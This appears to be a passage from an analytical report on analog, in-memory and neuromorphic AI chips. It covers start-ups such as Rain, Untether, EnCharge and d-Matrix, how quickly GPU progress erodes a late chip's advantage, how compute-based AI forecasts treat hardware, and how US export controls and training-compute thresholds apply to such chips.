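Rain AI made the boldest promises. The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* reported that its chip would offer 100 times the processing power of GPUs and 10,000 times the energy efficiency in training. OpenAI's 2019 letter of intent to buy $51 million of the chips was non-binding. According to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, the agreement depended on a successful pilot, and OpenAI never bought any chips. After Rain failed to find a buyer, OpenAI took some of its patents. AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision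 Hits Financial Hurdles* says the company had been looking for a $3 million loan to stay open.

Untether is a more instructive failure because its chips worked. It shipped two generations of them, and XPU.pub's *Untether tombstone* credits them with superior power efficiency. In October 2024 the company claimed three times the energy efficiency of competitors in data centres and six times in devices outside them (Verdict repeats both figures). It closed eight months later after failing to raise more money, and AMD hired its engineers. A threefold advantage in energy efficiency evidently wasn't enough to make up for a small company's software and uncertain future.

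Start-ups with ordinary digital designs fail too, so these closures don't prove that the underlying technology is bad. But the delays are informative. EnCharge once planned to start production in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Encharge Recharges In-memory Compute*. It announced its EN100 chip in May 2025, and by November 2026 it had not published a price, shipment figures or benchmarks. Mythic, founded in 2012, is still at an early stage in data centres.

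### What customers can buy

d-Matrix is furthest along in data centres. d-Matrix announced in June 2026 that its Corsair cards were in full production, and a cloud company called Parasail has installed them alongside NVIDIA GPUs. The GPUs do prefill and Corsair does decode, the same kind of division that NVIDIA uses with its Groq-based racks. The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership* reports that NVIDIA plans to put money into the company. So the in-memory design with the best commercial prospects is digital, and its makers sell it as an addition to GPUs.

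Analog products are for small devices. Microchip licenses an analog flash circuit to other chip designers, and UDN's *AnalogAI 首款邊緣 AI 處理器導入 SST 技術 功耗壓至1瓦以下* describes a customer that wants to use the circuit in robots, drones and vehicles on a watt or less. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem's newest design holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need 125 of these chips. The company is targeting an efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W.

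EnCharge's EN100 has the most detailed specifications of the analog chips. It performs 200 TOPS on 8.25 watts, or 24 TOPS/W. EnCharge's chief executive cites a higher figure, 150 TOPS/W, for matrix multiplication in chips of this kind, and Peddie attributes the gap to data movement, memory and control. If the 200 TOPS are 8-bit operations, which EnCharge doesn't specify, the EN100 is about three times as efficient as a Rubin GPU at its peak.

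The EN100 has no such advantage for decode, because it keeps large models in ordinary low-power DRAM and has to fetch the weights, at up to 68 GB/s. That is 8.2 GB/s per watt, against 8.3 to 10.7 for Rubin. Peddie calculates that a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits could produce at most about 10 tokens per second on one chip. This may be fast enough for a laptop, but the chip doesn't solve the memory problem that made in-memory computing attractive.

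### The cost of arriving late

Suppose a new chip is A times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes T years to reach the market, while GPUs improve by a factor of g each year. Its advantage on arrival is

A / g^T.

The right value of g depends on the job. Between the A100 and Rubin, g was about 1.1 for memory bandwidth per watt, 1.35 for 8-bit arithmetic per watt, and up to 1.7 for arithmetic per watt if we count the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

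| Yearly GPU gain | A = 10, after 3 years | A = 10, after 5 years | A = 10, after 10 years | A = 100, after 5 years | A = 100, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 62 | 39 |
| 1.35 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 22 | 5.0 |
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

A value below 1 means GPUs have overtaken the new chip. If GPUs improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, a tenfold advantage lasts 7.7 years, and the threefold advantage Untether claims lasts less than four. The top row is the most relevant to single-user decode, and there the new chip keeps its advantage for much longer.

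The formula assumes the new chip's design stays fixed while GPUs improve. A team that moves its design to a newer process or to numbers with fewer bits during development keeps more of its lead, and g should then be the GPU's yearly gain divided by the new chip's. This will probably be harder for analog designs than for digital ones, because converters shrink less than logic does.

Unconventional AI has the most ambitious target, a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency. Its founder, Naveen Rao, previously sold a chip company to Intel. He told Nellis, in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, that the company had expected to need five years to develop a product, and that AI tools had since sped up the work. If it took five years and met its target, its advantage would still be about 70-fold if GPU efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year. Almost all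 the uncertainty is in whether it can reach the 1,000-fold target, since it has only just made its first test chip. Intel's Lip-Bu Tan expects his own new architecture to take 10 to 15 years. If GPU efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year, any advantage smaller than 20-fold would be gone after 10 years.

### How AI forecasts treat hardware

Many forecasts of advanced AI start from the amount of computing needed to train it. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's draft report on biological anchors (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates on comparisons with biology, which ranged from one human lifetime of brain activity, about 10^24 operations, to the whole of evolution, about 10^41. She then estimated when someone could afford the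 training run as computing prices fell, budgets rose and algorithms improved. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In Cotra's model, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years before levelling off later in the century. The model doesn't represent new kinds of chips separately, so they could appear only as a change in the price curve. A tenfold drop in price would equal 8.3 years of the modelled decline, but it would bring the forecast date forward by less because budgets also grow and algorithms improve.

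Later work has the same structure. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu deliberately considered only smaller transistors and more cores, and concluded that this kind of progress would end between 2027 and 2035. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models hardware as improving faster when more research, including research by AI, goes into it, but doesn't distinguish between types of chip. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024), Sevilla and colleagues assumed continued progress in GPUs and estimated that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030. They expected power and chip supply to be the tightest limits.

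None of these forecasts includes a switch to analog or neuromorphic computing as a separate event with a date and a probability. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario about rapid AI progress, comes closest to including new hardware. It assumes AI companies will run their models on specialised inference chips, but those chips are digital.

That omission is defensible for training in the next few years, but less so for inference, where Groq's and d-Matrix's chips are already faster than GPUs by more than a year's normal progress.

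### What a tenfold gain is worth

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold, a one-off tenfold gain is worth

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years of trend.

Every later milestone that depends on training compute would arrive up to 1.4 years sooner, but growth afterwards would be no faster than before.

| Growth in training compute per year | Tenfold gain | 100-fold gain |
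|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

New hardware therefore matters more if growth slows. If power shortages held growth to twofold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency would equal more than three years of growth and would also relieve the shortage.

These figures assume that ten times the energy efficiency means ten times the computing. This is roughly true for a company that has plenty of money but can't get more electricity. It is badly wrong for a company limited by its budget, because most of the money goes on chips and staff. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) puts energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model. If energy is 5% of the cost and falls tenfold, the same budget buys about 5% more computing, equal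 to about ten days of growth at the trend rate.

### More copies, faster copies and better models

More efficient inference alone would not make a model more capable, but it would let people run more copies of it. A 70-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s with batching would probably use about 5 joules per token. At that rate, a data centre with 100 megawatts for its accelerators could produce 20 million tokens per second, enough for 2 million copies at 10 tokens per second each. Hardware that used a tenth of the energy per token could run 20 million copies on the same power.

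Speed is a separate benefit. If an AI agent has to finish one step before starting the next, running ten copies doesn't help, but a chip that produces tokens three times as fast cuts the time spent generating text to a third. Chips that keep model weights in SRAM already offer this kind of speedup. The whole project speeds up by less if the agent also has to wait for experiments, other software or people.

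Inference hardware can also speed up training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers is the same decode work as in ordinary inference. If generation takes half of a run's energy and new hardware makes it ten times as efficient, the same power supports 1.8 times as much training, equal to about four and a half months of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. This works best with digital chips, because the weights change throughout the run and an analog array would have to be slowly rewritten each time they did.

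### Does advanced AI need new hardware?

Rao argues that energy has become the basic limit on AI. 최 (2026), in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*, reports his view that raising electricity generation by 10 to 20% would take 20 years. Rao regards the brain's 20 watts as proof that physics allows a far better solution, and calls the comparison with today's megawatts embarrassing. Sam Altman invested in Rain in 2018. When the company later raised another $25 million, Rain Neuromorphics quoted him in its announcement as hoping that its approach would "one day help to enable true artificial general intelligence".

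The claim about electricity is too strong for the world, where generation has recently grown by 2 to 4% a year. It is closer to true in the United States, where generation barely grew for more than a decade. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That increase is about 1.5% of the electricity the world generates. Rao's argument is more serious when applied to individual grids, which may still be unable to connect large data centres quickly.

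The opposing view is that existing chips have been good enough so far and have room to improve. All the leading language models were trained on GPUs, TPUs or similar digital chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional processors could eventually perform about 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Rubin's peak is 15 to 19 trillion, so GPUs would take another 18 or 19 years to reach that limit if their efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and it excludes the separate memory, where decode uses much of its energy.

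Memory may also run short before electricity does. Patel and Singh report that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should last until at least the end of 2027. A design that needs less HBM could be useful even if it saved no energy. But Raptor needs custom DRAM from the same few manufacturers, and each card holds only 32 GB. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which d-Matrix uses in its projections, would need 44 cards just to store its weights at 4 bits each.

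The evidence suggests that AI can keep advancing for at least several years without a new type of hardware. Such hardware would matter more if power limits became severe or people wanted to run very large numbers of AI agents.

### China and rules based on chip performance

US export controls restrict China's access to advanced GPUs and the equipment for making them. Chips that perform well even when made with older manufacturing processes could reduce the effect of both restrictions. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2025 that Chinese institutions publish about twice as many chip-research papers as American ones, and its analysts warned that existing controls would matter less if new types of chip reached the market. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas et al., 2025) describes Chinese scientists' interest in brain-inspired alternatives to large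 language models.

Chinese companies are turning some of the laboratory results into products. *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Anatrix developed its AX100 from Peking University's equation solver in about a year and can manufacture it on mature processes. The company says that in tests with two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update the models' parameters by 92% and 56%. The article doesn't give the models' sizes.

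Stacked flash may matter more in the long run, because it is the only analog memory dense enough for the largest models. China's YMTC already mass-produces it for storage, but would still need to combine it with accurate converters and solve the same problems as IBM and Micron.

The US rules cover unconventional chips in principle. The October 2022 version named memristor-based, analog and spiking units, and the October 2023 version lists in-memory processors. The main test multiplies a chip's peak TOPS by the number of bits per operation, and a chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled. A lower threshold applies to chips with a high score per square millimetre, but the area includes only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors used at about 16 nm and below.

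| Hardware | TOPS × bits | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 140,000 | 19.2 TB/s |
| Analog flash for 8 billion weights, if built as one chip | 7,400 | Weights stay in place |
| EN100, if its figure is for 8 bits | 1,600 | 0.07 TB/s |
| SK Hynix AiMX card at full speed, all dies together | 260 | 16 TB/s inside the memory |
| One Loihi 2 chip | 140 | Weights stay in place |

The rule scores chips by how much arithmetic they can do, which is reasonable for training but can miss hardware that is good at decode. AiMX, for example, has nearly as much bandwidth as a Rubin GPU but less than a five-hundredth of its score, because it does so little arithmetic. US officials have partly recognised this weakness. They restricted exports of HBM in December 2024, and in January 2026 they included a limit on DRAM bandwidth in the conditions for licensing some GPUs to China.

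None of this stops a Chinese company from selling a chip designed and made in China. The US can affect such a chip mainly through controls on manufacturing equipment, which are weaker for older processes.

Rules based on training compute have a different problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A multiplication done with electric current is strictly neither an integer nor a floating-point operation, so regulators would have to count the digital operations it replaces. Running a model in ordinary use wouldn't count towards these thresholds, even if better inference hardware let a company run ten times as many copies.

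### What would change a forecast

For inference, the best evidence would be repeat orders from a large cloud company. A first order may only be a trial, and Rain's letter of intent shows that an early promise can mean little. If d-Matrix delivers Raptor in 2027 and outside tests confirm a large part of its projected 4.7-fold advantage in throughput per card over HBM-based designs, forecasters should expect the same number of cards to run more AI agents, and to run them faster. If Raptor is two years late, GPUs will have closed some of that gap.

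An independent test of an analog card running a model with at least 7 billion parameters would also be useful, provided the weights stayed in the analog cells, as would a sharp rise in capacity. TetraMem would need about seven doublings to go from 64 million weights on one chip to 8 billion, or 14 years at one doubling every two years. Analog flash could reach 8 billion much sooner if a memory maker committed a production line to it.

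These results would justify changing forecasts of training compute only through their effect on reinforcement learning. Any other change would require evidence that analog arrays can train large models. If growth in training compute slowed, the new hardware would matter more even if it had not improved.
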